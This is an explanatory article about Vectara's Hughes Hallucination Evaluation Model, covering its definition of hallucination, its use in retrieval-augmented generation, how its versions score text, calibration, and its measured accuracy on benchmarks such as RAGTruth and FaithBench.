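# Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) and its open release

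## The problem HHEM addresses and its release in November 2023

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a small AI model that compares two pieces of text and estimates whether the first supports the second. Vectara, a company that sells AI search and question answering to businesses, released it in November 2023 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. Developers mostly use it to check summaries and answers that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce from a source document. HHEM returns a factual consistency score from 0, meaning the source gives the text no support, to 1, meaning the source fully supports it. Users normally treat text that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara also runs a public leaderboard that uses HHEM to rank LLMs by how often their summaries contain unsupported material.

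### What counts as a hallucination

On HHEM's model card, the page that documents the model on Hugging Face, Vectara defines a text as hallucinated when another text, given as evidence, does not support it, whether or not the hallucinated text is true. This differs from common usage, in which a hallucination is any falsehood that a chatbot makes up. In the card's example, the source is the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin". If an LLM working from that source answers that the capital is Paris, the answer is true but hallucinated, because it came from the LLM's training and not from the source. An answer of Berlin would count as consistent.

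This makes more sense for something like a company's refund policy than for geography, where it looks perverse. An LLM may have been trained on thousands of refund policies, but a plausible answer based on those won't help a customer of this company.

Simon Hughes, the researcher who led the project, gave real examples of hallucinations in the launch post, Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. One source passage reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse and arrested a man. Google's PaLM model summarized this as a find of cannabis worth an estimated £100,000. Hughes counted both the cannabis and the price as hallucinations, though the price is the worse error because nobody could infer it from the source, whereas most readers would infer cannabis from "grow house". Other errors only rearrange information from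 the source. Vectara's April 2024 blog post *HHEM v2* gives an example in which the source lists a top weight of 2 kg for goldfish and 8 kg for koi carp, but the summary mentions goldfish of 8 kg. A simple check for shared vocabulary would miss this mistake because every word and number in the summary also appears in the source.

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these types. Some call added material "extrinsic" hallucination, whereas *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, classes everything HHEM detects as "intrinsic" and distinguishes it from factual accuracy. The distinction from factual accuracy matters more, and Vectara has blurred it in its publicity. In the press release, Vectara (2023) presented the leaderboard as a measure of "LLM factual accuracy". The leaderboard's documentation, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), defends this by calling faithfulness in summaries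 "a good analogue" for how truthful a model is overall. That may be true, but Vectara offered no evidence for it there, and an LLM could stick closely to documents and still be badly informed without them.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Vectara built HHEM mainly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a way of making an LLM answer from documents instead of from what it learned in training. An organization first collects text, such as PDFs, web pages and records from its business software. When a user asks a question, a search system picks out the passages that seem relevant. The software then passes the question and those passages to the LLM, with an instruction to use only the passages. The LLM writes an answer, typically a short summary of them.

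Hughes compared a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training to closed-book question answering, and a RAG system to open-book question answering. In a RAG system, the knowledge comes from search results, and the LLM acts as what Hughes called a "reader", condensing the text it is given.

That change makes checking feasible. A closed-book answer has no particular text to be compared against, since outsiders do not know exactly what data went into each LLM. Hughes told Cade Metz of the New York Times, in a story that also ran in India as DT Next's *Beware*, that measuring chatbots' hallucinations in general would mean looking "at all of the world's information". Vectara added that a detector that worked without a reference text would probably have to be as large as the LLMs it was checking. With RAG, the evidence is in the prompt, so the detector needs a good grasp of the language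 but little other knowledge.

RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, because an LLM can ignore the instruction to stay within the retrieved passages, or misreport them. Connelly (2023) wrote in *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems*, a companion post for Vectara's launch, that the model was needed because a business that gives an LLM good documents still has no way of knowing whether the LLM kept to them.

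HHEM covers only this last stage. If the search step fetches an outdated policy and the LLM summarizes it faithfully, the answer is wrong but should still score well. Hughes wrote in the launch post that testing LLMs as readers gives an estimate of a RAG system's accuracy, provided that the search results are accurate.

### Entailment and the order of the texts

HHEM builds on natural language inference, a task older than chatbots. The task is to decide whether one text, called the premise, entails another, called the hypothesis, meaning roughly that someone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. The standard datasets label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For HHEM, the premise is the source and the hypothesis is the text being checked. HHEM combines the last two labels, since a summary is unsupported whether it contradicts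 its source or adds something the source never mentions. Vectara started the first version from a network trained on natural language inference, then trained it further on pairs labeled for factual consistency.

Entailment is directional, so the order of the texts matters. In an example on Vectara's current model card, the premise is "I visited the United States" and the hypothesis is "I visited Iowa." The hypothesis is hallucinated because the trip could have been to another state. If the texts are swapped, the hypothesis is consistent. For a similar pair, the card lists scores from HHEM-2.1-Open, the 2024 open version. The score is 0.65 when the premise places the speaker in California and the hypothesis places them in the United States, and 0.13 when the two are swapped.

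The California pair shows that the definition is imprecise. The premise does not include the fact that California is in the United States, so the reader has to supply it. "Support" must therefore allow some background knowledge, enough to connect California with the United States but not enough to replace Berlin with Paris. The definition does not specify how much is allowed, and the cannabis in the PaLM summary is a borderline case. In practice, HHEM's training examples determine what it counts as support.

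The test checks whether the source supports the summary, so it does not penalize omissions. Vectara acknowledged in the leaderboard's documentation that a system that copied sentences straight from the document would have a hallucination rate of zero, and said that the quality of summaries needs a separate evaluation.

Users also have to decide what goes into the premise. An answer such as "Yes, within 30 days" makes little sense without the question. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), an outside comparison of detectors, reports that HHEM performed better when the premise included the user's question as well as the retrieved passages.

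### Vectara and the release

Amr Awadallah, Amin Ahmad and Tallat Shafaat founded Vectara in 2020, according to AI Engineer's conference page *Enterprise Deep Research*. Awadallah had earlier co-founded the data company Cloudera and been a vice president at Google Cloud. He was Vectara's chief executive when HHEM came out, but AI Engineer now lists Shafaat as chief executive. In November 2023 Vectara had about 30 employees and $28.5 million in seed funding. Its product was a RAG service that answered questions from a client's private emails and files.

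Vectara therefore had a commercial interest in measuring hallucination, because it wanted businesses to trust RAG and depended on other firms' LLMs to write the answers. Connelly disclosed that Vectara was then using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which were on the leaderboard, for its customers' summaries.

Hughes, an AI researcher and machine-learning engineer, uploaded the first files to Hugging Face on October 25, 2023, according to the commit history of Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*. Vectara announced the release on November 6, calling the model simply the Hallucination Evaluation Model. Later that year, the company added Hughes's name to the front in his honor, as it explained in a guest post for Hugging Face (2024). It has also dedicated the model card to his memory.

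The main part of the release was the model's weights, the 184 million trained numbers that determine its scores. Vectara published them under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including in commercial products. Connelly said Vectara chose this license so that users could tune the model to their own needs. Vectara also released the leaderboard, which covered 11 LLMs at launch, and a file containing the source documents and each LLM's summaries of them. It had started from about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail corpus, a standard research collection. Because the texts were public, anyone who doubted a ranking could read the summaries or run a different detector over them.

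Hughes said in the press release that organizations that want to deploy chatbots "need a clear view of the risks", and that Vectara was opening the model and the leaderboard "so that anyone can contribute to this important conversation." The company also invited OpenAI, Cohere, Google and Anthropic to help define an industry standard, and suggested that regulators would need such measuring tools. It added that developers could use the model to test Vectara's own platform.

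In the launch post, Hughes promised that Vectara would keep improving the open-source model "and release updated versions as it improves." He also announced that the company would build the scores into its paid service. Vectara did both. It released HHEM-2.1-Open in 2024, but offers the stronger HHEM-2.3 only through its platform.

### Why a small classifier

In a post published at the same time as Vectara's press release, Hughes tested HHEM against three existing families of detectors. All three came from summarization research, where people had been working on factual consistency since before ChatGPT. His comparison doesn't support the press release's claim that no objectively verifiable method of detecting hallucinations had existed before.

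SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences, runs a natural language inference model on the pairs, and combines the results into one score. TrueTeacher, from Google, uses a very large language model to label machine-written summaries as consistent or not, then trains a smaller model on those labels. AlignScore trains one model on data from many language tasks, including inference, question answering and paraphrase detection, all recast as judging whether one text supports another. HHEM is the same kind of system. In Vectara's measurements it scored slightly higher than the others on average, so its novelty in November 2023 lay less in its method than in its release as a compact model with a commercial license and a running public ranking.

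The launch material also explains why Vectara did not simply use human raters. Human ratings go out of date as soon as a company updates its LLM, and outsiders cannot rerun them. Vectara also argued that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building an LLM that produces none, and that a detector can stand in for human raters as long as its scores correlate highly with theirs. The first claim is plausible, since the detector can compare the source text with the LLM's output. The argument depends mostly on whether the scores correlate that well, which only tests against human labels can settle.

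The other alternative was an LLM judge, where a general-purpose LLM such as GPT-4 is given the source and the summary and asked whether one supports the other. Vectara argued against this mainly in 2024, after the launch. Its case is strongest on speed and cost, because a RAG service that scores every answer pays for each check and makes the user wait for it. In the April 2024 post, Vectara said its own check took under 50 milliseconds in most cases, against a few seconds for a judge built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a later post, reports that RAGAS, a toolkit that uses an LLM to check answers, could take up to 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a long source, while HHEM-2.1 needed 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card. These are the vendor's figures, and they involve a GPT-4 version from June 2023, so the exact ratios are out of date. HHEM is almost certainly still faster, though,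 because it is much smaller.

Vectara's second objection was that an LLM judge creates an "echo chamber", because it may share blind spots with the model it evaluates. This objection is weaker than the first because Vectara reported no experiment on it and had argued nearly the opposite in its April post, which said that LLMs have an advantage in evaluating their own output and that HHEM was at a disadvantage on a benchmark containing GPT-written text. HHEM is also a language model, which Hughes described as small and fine-tuned. It only produces a score, so it cannot invent a sentence, but the score can be wrong. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Metz's story that the detector "could be fooled".

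A third argument, about stability, is stronger. Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges with a published prompt and found that the balance between missed hallucinations and false alarms was nearly the reverse of what other researchers had reported. The company suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. It did not prove this, but downloaded weights stay the same until the user replaces them, and users of a hosted LLM have no such assurance.

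Vectara later changed its position on accuracy. Its 2025 paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge that uses a few human-annotated examples, and presents it as a remedy for the limitations of HHEM and other existing detectors.

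## How HHEM scores a text and what changed between versions

HHEM is the name of several networks. Anyone can download HHEM-1.0-Open, from November 2023, and HHEM-2.1-Open, from August 2024. Both score on the same scale, but Vectara built them on different language models, so a 0.7 from one does not mean the same as a 0.7 from the other. Vectara also runs commercial versions on its own platform but has published much less about them.

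### HHEM-1.0-Open

Vectara built the first version on DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model that analyzes text but does not generate it. On the original model card, Vectara describes HHEM-1.0-Open as a cross-encoder, which means it joins the source and the text being checked into one sequence, with a separator between them, and processes the whole sequence at once. Search engines often turn each text into a list of numbers separately and then compare the lists, which is faster but loses detail. A cross-encoder can relate every word of a summary to every word of the source, which helps it detect, for example, when a summary gives a koi carp's weight of 8 kg to a goldfish.

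The network's output is a single number, z, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A standard formula, the logistic function, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score s is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 2, and 0.12 when z is −2. Applying the usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore the same as checking whether z is positive.

In one of the card's examples, a man in the source walks into a bar and buys a drink, and the text being checked is "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". The text scores 0.61, a z of only 0.45. That seems fair, since the source leaves open whether the drink was alcoholic and whether he drank it. In another, a boy in the source is jumping on a skateboard on a red bridge, and the text puts him on the sidewalk of a blue bridge. That text scores 0.0002, a z of about −8.5.

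The two texts together can be at most 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 380 English words. This is tight for RAG, where the source often consists of several retrieved passages, and even for news. A quarter of the articles behind Vectara's leaderboard had about 424 words or more, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. If the software cuts off the end of a source to make it fit, a summary sentence that relies on the missing part will look like a hallucination.

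Training had two stages. The first was natural language inference, for which Vectara's model card lists two standard collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI. The example script on the card then replaces the network's three outputs, one for each inference label, with a single output. The second stage used pairs of a source and a text, labeled 1 if the source supports the text and 0 if not, and adjusted the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels.

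Vectara names three datasets for this later stage. FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia. VitaminC pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, so one version may support a claim that the other contradicts. PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but do not always mean the same thing. PAWS probably helps HHEM with reversals. Hughes found one in an LLM's summary, which said the boxer Manny Pacquiao was a fan of Mark Wahlberg, when Wahlberg was the fan. On the model card, HHEM gives a shortened version of this example a score of about 0.003.

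None of these three datasets is a collection of summaries, although Vectara calls them summarization datasets. Unless Vectara used others that it did not name, it trained HHEM-1.0-Open only on short claims and sentence pairs, and the model had to generalize from these to whole summaries.

### HHEM-2.1-Open

For HHEM-2.1-Open, the second open version, Vectara switched to FLAN-T5-base, a Google language model trained to follow written instructions. The full FLAN-T5-base has 250 million parameters, as *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) notes, but HHEM-2.1-Open has only about 110 million. T5 models have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. HHEM doesn't generate text, so it needs only the encoder and a small classification layer on top. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, the documentation for a converted copy of the model,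 describes this structure.

The software puts both texts into a fixed prompt. The prompt starts with a padding marker, a symbol with no meaning of its own, followed by the words "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" Next come the source, labeled "Premise", and the text being checked, labeled "Hypothesis". The network can only return numbers, even though the prompt reads like a question to a chatbot.

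The classification layer produces two numbers for each position in the sequence, h for the label "hallucinated" and c for the label "consistent". HHEM uses only the two at the first position, where the padding marker stands. The encoder mixes information from the whole sequence into every position, so these two numbers can reflect both texts. The score is

s = e^c / (e^h + e^c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − h)))

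This is the formula from version 1.0 with the gap c − h in place of z. A score above 0.5 means c is larger than h.

The new format broke existing software. Vectara put HHEM-2.1-Open on the same Hugging Face page as the old model, so programs that fetched the latest files by name got the new model instead. In *New Commit Causing Inference Error*, a user named izimmerman reported that code joining the texts with the old separator had stopped working. Vectara's staff replied that users now had to supply the prompt themselves or call a function that adds it. Open weights stay the same only for users who keep their own copy or specify a revision.

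HHEM-2.1-Open has no hard limit on input length. Long inputs may trigger a warning that they exceed the maximum, but Vectara tells users to ignore it because it is left over from T5. The model may still perform less well on long inputs. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of the open and commercial versions, notes that T5 was originally trained mostly on short inputs.

The model needs less than 600 MB of memory at 32-bit precision. Its 110 million weights, at four bytes each, take up about 440 MB of that. Vectara measured just under 1.5 seconds to score a premise and hypothesis totaling 2,000 tokens on an Intel Xeon w7-3445. This is a high-end workstation chip, though Vectara calls it a desktop processor, and an office laptop would probably take longer. Still, a user can check text without a graphics card and without sending confidential documents to another company.

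### Worked examples

In one example pair on Vectara's current model card, the source gives Berlin as the capital of France and the text gives Paris. The second version scores this pair 0.011, which corresponds to a gap c − h of about −4.5. In this case at least, the source outweighs what the network learned about France in training.

The California pair scores 0.647 in the consistent order, a gap of 0.6, and 0.129 when swapped, a gap of −1.9. The first score is a weak pass for an inference that nearly every reader would accept, and a user who raised the threshold to 0.7 to catch more hallucinations would flag it. An inference that depends less on geography scores higher. Given a text in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, the claim that the person is outdoors on a horse scores 0.897.

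HHEM-1.0-Open gave the horse pair 0.996. The score for the Wahlberg reversal rose from about 0.003 in the first version to 0.054 in the second. Three pairs appear on both cards, and the newer model's scores for all three are less extreme but on the same side of the threshold. Vectara picked these sentences as illustrations, and they are far shorter than most RAG sources, so they are weak evidence of how often either model is right.

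A longer example, from Vectara's August 2024 announcement, uses a short description of the film *Boyhood* that names the main character and three actors but no director or writer. The summary repeats much of the description and adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but Taylor was not one of its writers. Both additions count as hallucinations, even the true one, because the description contains neither. HHEM-1.0-Open scored the summary 0.979, close to full support, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.258.

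The source and summary fit easily within 512 tokens, so the length limit does not explain the first version's mistake. The faithful half of the summary may have outweighed the invented half. The 0.258 score came from the commercial HHEM-2.1, and Vectara did not give a score for HHEM-2.1-Open, the downloadable version.

HHEM returns one score for a whole text and does not identify the sentence at fault. To locate an error, users can split a summary into separate claims and score each one. Vectara's researchers tried this in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using the LLM Llama 3.3 to split the summaries. But this adds an LLM to the process, and much of HHEM's appeal is that it doesn't need one.

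### Calibration

The formulas above do not make HHEM's score a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If HHEM is calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score around 0.8 will be consistent with their sources.

Vectara introduced calibration on its platform in spring 2024. *Automating Hallucination Detection*, its March announcement of the commercial Factual Consistency Score, equates a score of 0.98 with a 98% likelihood of factual accuracy. In April, Vectara described HHEM-2.0, the model behind the Factual Consistency Score, and said that 0.8 meant an 80% chance that the output was consistent with the input. This is the chance that the whole text is consistent, not the share of sentences that the source supports. A long summary with one small invention should get a low score, because Vectara's platform documentation,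 *Hallucination evaluation*, counts even minor inaccuracies.

HHEM-2.0's raw scores clustered near 0 and 1, which Vectara took as a sign of overconfidence and perhaps of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Vectara then calibrated the scores, using human labels to convert each one into a probability. The calibrated scores were more spread out, and the peak at the low end moved to between 0.1 and 0.2.

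Vectara took the human labels from the test portion of AggreFact and the summarization part of RAGTruth. AggreFact collects summaries from several generations of summarization systems, and RAGTruth contains responses from LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Vectara reported HHEM-2.0's accuracy on both benchmarks in the same post. It did not publish a check of the probabilities on any other data.

That omission matters because calibration can fail when hallucinations are more or less common than in the calibration data. Suppose half the calibration texts were hallucinated. Among texts scoring 0.8, consistent ones would then outnumber hallucinated ones by four to one. Now suppose a company's chatbot hallucinates in only one answer out of 20, so that consistent answers outnumber hallucinated ones by 19 to one overall. If its answers otherwise resemble the calibration texts, the odds that an answer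 scoring 0.8 is consistent become 4 × 19, or 76 to 1, and the true probability is about 99%. If the chatbot instead hallucinated more often than the calibration texts did, the scores would overstate the probability that its answers are consistent.

There is no good evidence that either open version is calibrated. The HHEM-1.0-Open card calls the output a probability, but a note Vectara later added to the card presents the calibrated score as an improvement in its platform's version. The current card for HHEM-2.1-Open does not mention calibration. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says HHEM is calibrated and multilingual, but it cites only the open model's page and describes the DeBERTa network of version 1.0. The entry seems to have merged three versions.

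Vectara's own comparison gives some reason to doubt that the open model's scores are calibrated probabilities. On RAGTruth summaries that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, Vectara found that the median score from HHEM-2.1-Open was at least 0.643, whatever the length of the source. Proving miscalibration would also require the scores of the consistent summaries. But anyone who uses the open model should treat 0.8 as better than 0.6, not as an 80% chance that the text is consistent with its source, and should set the threshold using their own labeled examples.

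### Open and commercial versions

| Version | Announced | Availability | Base model | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | November 2023 | Open weights | DeBERTa-v3-base | English |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | Vectara's platform | Not stated | 3 |
| HHEM-2.1 | August 2024 | Vectara's platform | Not stated | 3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | August 2024 | Open weights | FLAN-T5-base | English |
| Update without a version number | January 2025 | Vectara's platform | Not stated | 8 |
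| HHEM-2.3 | After January 2025 | Vectara's platform | Not stated | 11 |

Vectara has reserved languages other than English for paying customers. HHEM-2.0 and HHEM-2.1 covered English, German and French, and HHEM-2.1 could check a French answer against German documents. When a user asked in June 2024 about a new open version, Vectara replied that it would "remain English-only". The commercial model gained Portuguese, Spanish, Arabic, simplified Chinese and Korean in January 2025, and HHEM-2.3 also covers Russian, Japanese and Hindi.

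The commercial versions have also come to handle longer texts. Vectara advertised HHEM-2.0 as having an unlimited context window, limited only by hardware. Yet Vectara's January 2025 announcement, *HHEM*, describes an increase from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the platform evidently had a limit in practice. Checking 8,192 tokens took under 1.5 seconds, and checking 16,384 took about 5. The time more than triples when the length doubles, as expected from a network that compares every token with every other. HHEM-2.3 uses what Vectara calls "a more advanced model" with a much longer context window than T5, but the company did not name the model.

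Both open versions carry the Apache 2.0 license, which allows others to modify and redistribute them. Familiar Tools, for example, converted HHEM-2.1-Open to a format that runs without Python or Vectara's own code, and found that the converted model's scores stayed within 0.001 of the original's.

Vectara disclosed less about how it trained HHEM-2.1-Open than HHEM-1.0-Open. For HHEM-1.0-Open, it named the starting model and at least the main datasets, and published an example training script. The script leaves out the data and the batch size, so an outsider could train a similar model but not reproduce the same one. In March 2026, Vectara's Hugging Face files for HHEM-2.1-Open consisted of the weights, the code to run them and the documentation, with no training data or script. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper by Vectara's researchers, says that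 "specific training details remain confidential", except that the training data included RAGTruth's training set. Vectara had not used RAGTruth to train HHEM-2.0.

Vectara calls HHEM-2.1-Open "open source" on the model card and "open-weights" in its comparison with HHEM-2.3. "Open-weights" is more accurate, because users can inspect the network, run it offline and train it further, but cannot check which examples it was trained on. With HHEM-2.3, users can only send texts to Vectara and get scores back.

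The open weights have not changed since 2024. A description of Vectara's leaderboard on the website DEV.co mentions a May 2026 update and still names HHEM-2.3 as the commercial version and HHEM-2.1-Open as the open one, so Vectara had probably released nothing newer by then.

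## How accurately HHEM detects unsupported claims

In most tests on LLM-written summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open has missed more than half of the hallucinated ones at the usual threshold of 0.5. It does better on short answers to questions. Vectara's commercial version misses fewer hallucinations in the company's own tests, but it still missed many in an outside test in 2026.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a detector checks 100 summaries, of which 20 contain hallucinations. It flags 10 summaries, and 8 of those really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags, in this case 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hallucinated, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

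F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 is 53%. F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower of the two.

Plain accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are uncommon. The detector judged 86 of the 100 summaries correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 80 right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detector's accuracy on hallucinated texts (40%) and on consistent ones (78 out of 80, or 97.5%), which gives about 69%. A detector that guesses, or never flags anything, gets 50%.

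All of these figures depend on the threshold. Researchers who want to avoid choosing one often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

### Vectara's tests in 2023 and 2024

When Vectara launched HHEM-1.0-Open in November 2023, it compared the model with SummaC, TrueTeacher and AlignScore. On TRUE, a research collection of 11 datasets, HHEM had an AUC of 0.872 and TrueTeacher had 0.864. Vectara left out two of the datasets because HHEM's base model had trained on them. The five TRUE datasets made up of summaries were more relevant, since Vectara was about to rank LLMs by their summaries. On those five, HHEM scored 0.850, behind both TrueTeacher (0.868) and AlignScore (0.854).

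HHEM also had the highest balanced accuracy, 76.4%, on a second collection, also called SummaC. Vectara tuned a separate threshold for each detector on each dataset in the collection. That makes the comparison fair, but someone who uses a threshold of 0.5 for every dataset should expect lower accuracy.

These collections mostly contain summaries by systems older than ChatGPT. Errors by newer LLMs proved harder to detect. In April 2024, Vectara reported that HHEM-2.0 had a balanced accuracy of 73% on AggreFact-SOTA, the part of the AggreFact benchmark with summaries by three older models, T5, BART and Pegasus. Its precision on RAGTruth's summaries, which newer LLMs wrote, was 81.48%, but its recall was 10.78%, meaning it missed almost nine in ten hallucinated summaries. Vectara still called the model "clearly superior" to GPT-3.5, whose reported recall was 1%.

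HHEM-2.1-Open did better. Vectara's model card gives these balanced accuracies, with GPT-4 in its June 2023 version:

| Benchmark | HHEM-1.0-Open | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-SOTA | 78.9% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 53.4% | 64.4% | 62.6% |
| RAGTruth questions | 52.6% | 74.3% | 74.1% |

Matching GPT-4 was an achievement at the time for a model with 110 million parameters, though HHEM's lead on RAGTruth questions is too small to be meaningful. On RAGTruth summaries, HHEM caught only 31.9% of the hallucinations and GPT-4 caught 27.0%. HHEM's balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent summaries.

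HHEM had an advantage over GPT-4 on RAGTruth because Vectara had trained it on that benchmark's training set, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt. The test examples were separate from the training examples but came from the same project. On AggreFact-SOTA, the new version of HHEM did slightly worse than the old one.

The card contains two arithmetic errors. It lists an F1 of 90.47% for HHEM-1.0-Open on AggreFact-SOTA, but the listed precision of 67.27% and recall of 70.81% give an F1 of about 69%. It also puts the lead over GPT-4 on that benchmark at 2.64 points, but its table gives 2.77. Neither error affects the balanced accuracies.

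### The gap between the open and commercial versions

In a comparison Vectara later published, HHEM-2.1-Open performed worse than the commercial HHEM-2.3. Vectara tested both models on RAGTruth and on TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, and grouped the examples in each by source length. On RAGTruth summaries, the open model's recall was at most 0.377 in any length group, while HHEM-2.3's was at least 0.758. The open model's median score for hallucinated summaries was above 0.5 in every group, so it classified most of them as supported. HHEM-2.3's median was at most 0.063.

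Vectara had a reason to want a large gap, since the post ends by inviting readers to try the paid product. There is also a problem with the data. Vectara said it chose the length cutoffs so that every group had at least 1,000 examples. But *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts RAGTruth's entire evaluation split at 2,675 examples across three tasks, too few for two groups of summaries and two of answers. Vectara must have used other RAGTruth examples, presumably from the training set. HHEM-2.1-Open did poorly on them despite having trained on that set. Vectara did not say whether HHEM-2.3 had also trained on it. If it had, part of the gap could come from familiarity with the examples.

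The TofuEval results are less exposed to this problem, and there the gap is smaller. They also complicate Vectara's explanation that the open model struggles with long sources:

| TofuEval subset | Source length | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum | Under 4,608 characters | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| MediaSum | Longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| MeetingBank | Under 4,608 characters | 63.4% | 77.9% |
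| MeetingBank | Longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

On MediaSum, the open model's balanced accuracy fell with longer sources, as Vectara expected. On MeetingBank, it rose by 15 points, and the model's median score for hallucinated summaries fell from 0.82 to 0.082. Vectara called that shift surprising and did not explain it. Something besides length clearly affects accuracy, and a user with long documents can't predict from these results whether accuracy will rise or fall.

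### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Vectara's staff and researchers from several universities built a harder test, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the hallucination leaderboard. It contains 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages, written by ten LLMs from eight model families. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts, with at least two reading each summary.

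The annotators used three labels for hallucinations. "Unwanted" covers clear errors that contradict the passage or invent something. "Benign" covers additions that the passage doesn't support but that a reader would accept because they follow from common knowledge or logic. "Questionable" covers cases where reasonable people might differ. Even specialists found the work hard, and their agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After the annotators discussed their differences, agreement reached 0.749 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, but it was lower when the borderline labels were included.

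HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 52.0% on FaithBench, barely better than guessing. The commercial HHEM-2.1 got 55.3%. Even the best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached only 62.3%. Every detector's most common mistake was to pass a summary that contained an unwanted hallucination.

These scores understate how well HHEM does on ordinary summaries. To save the annotators' time, Bao and colleagues kept only passages whose summaries had often caused disagreement among five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open. This selection tends to leave out obviously faithful summaries that all five correctly pass, and to keep summaries that at least one of them, often HHEM, misjudges. MiniCheck, a family of fact-checking models, was not among the five, so comparing it with HHEM on FaithBench alone is unfair to HHEM.

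A follow-up paper by an overlapping group, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gives a broader picture. It covers four datasets and tests HHEM both on whole summaries and claim by claim. For FaithBench, it leaves out the benign and questionable cases, which changes the whole-summary score slightly, to 52.6%. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracies were:

| Dataset | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
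|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-SOTA | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| TofuEval MeetingBank | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Average | 65.8% | 67.1% |

Checking claims separately improved HHEM's result on FaithBench by 14 points but worsened its results on two of the other three datasets. Part of the FaithBench gain probably comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the passages. They selected against HHEM's judgments of whole summaries, which puts its judgments of single claims at less of a disadvantage.

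GPT-4o, with the best prompt tested, averaged 77.4% on the same four datasets. Its lead over HHEM was largest on RAGTruth summaries, 85.1% against 64.4%, even though HHEM had been trained on RAGTruth. HHEM had narrowly beaten GPT-4 but fell behind within one generation of LLMs, and GPT-4o is itself now an old model. HHEM still did well for its size. It was the smallest model in the comparison and beat TrueTeacher, which has 11 billion parameters, by about three points on whole summaries. The best specialized detector, a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5%.

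The paper's proposal, FaithJudge, reached 84.0% on FaithBench. It gives an LLM the summary to check, along with the nine other summaries of the same passage and the human annotators' notes on those nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Without the annotated examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8%, so the examples account for most of the improvement. Because FaithJudge needs these examples, it suits a leaderboard, where every LLM summarizes the same passages, but not a company's chatbot, which answers new questions from documents that nobody has annotated.

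### Why HHEM misses a single false detail

If nine of a summary's ten claims match the source, the tenth makes it a hallucination, but the summary as a whole still looks much like a faithful one. HHEM's mistakes suggest that it does something like averaging over the claims, though it doesn't literally do this.

In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) tested HHEM on HaluEval, a benchmark for which an LLM deliberately wrote hallucinations. In question answering, where the answers are short, HHEM flagged 67.2% of the hallucinated answers, but it flagged only 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries.

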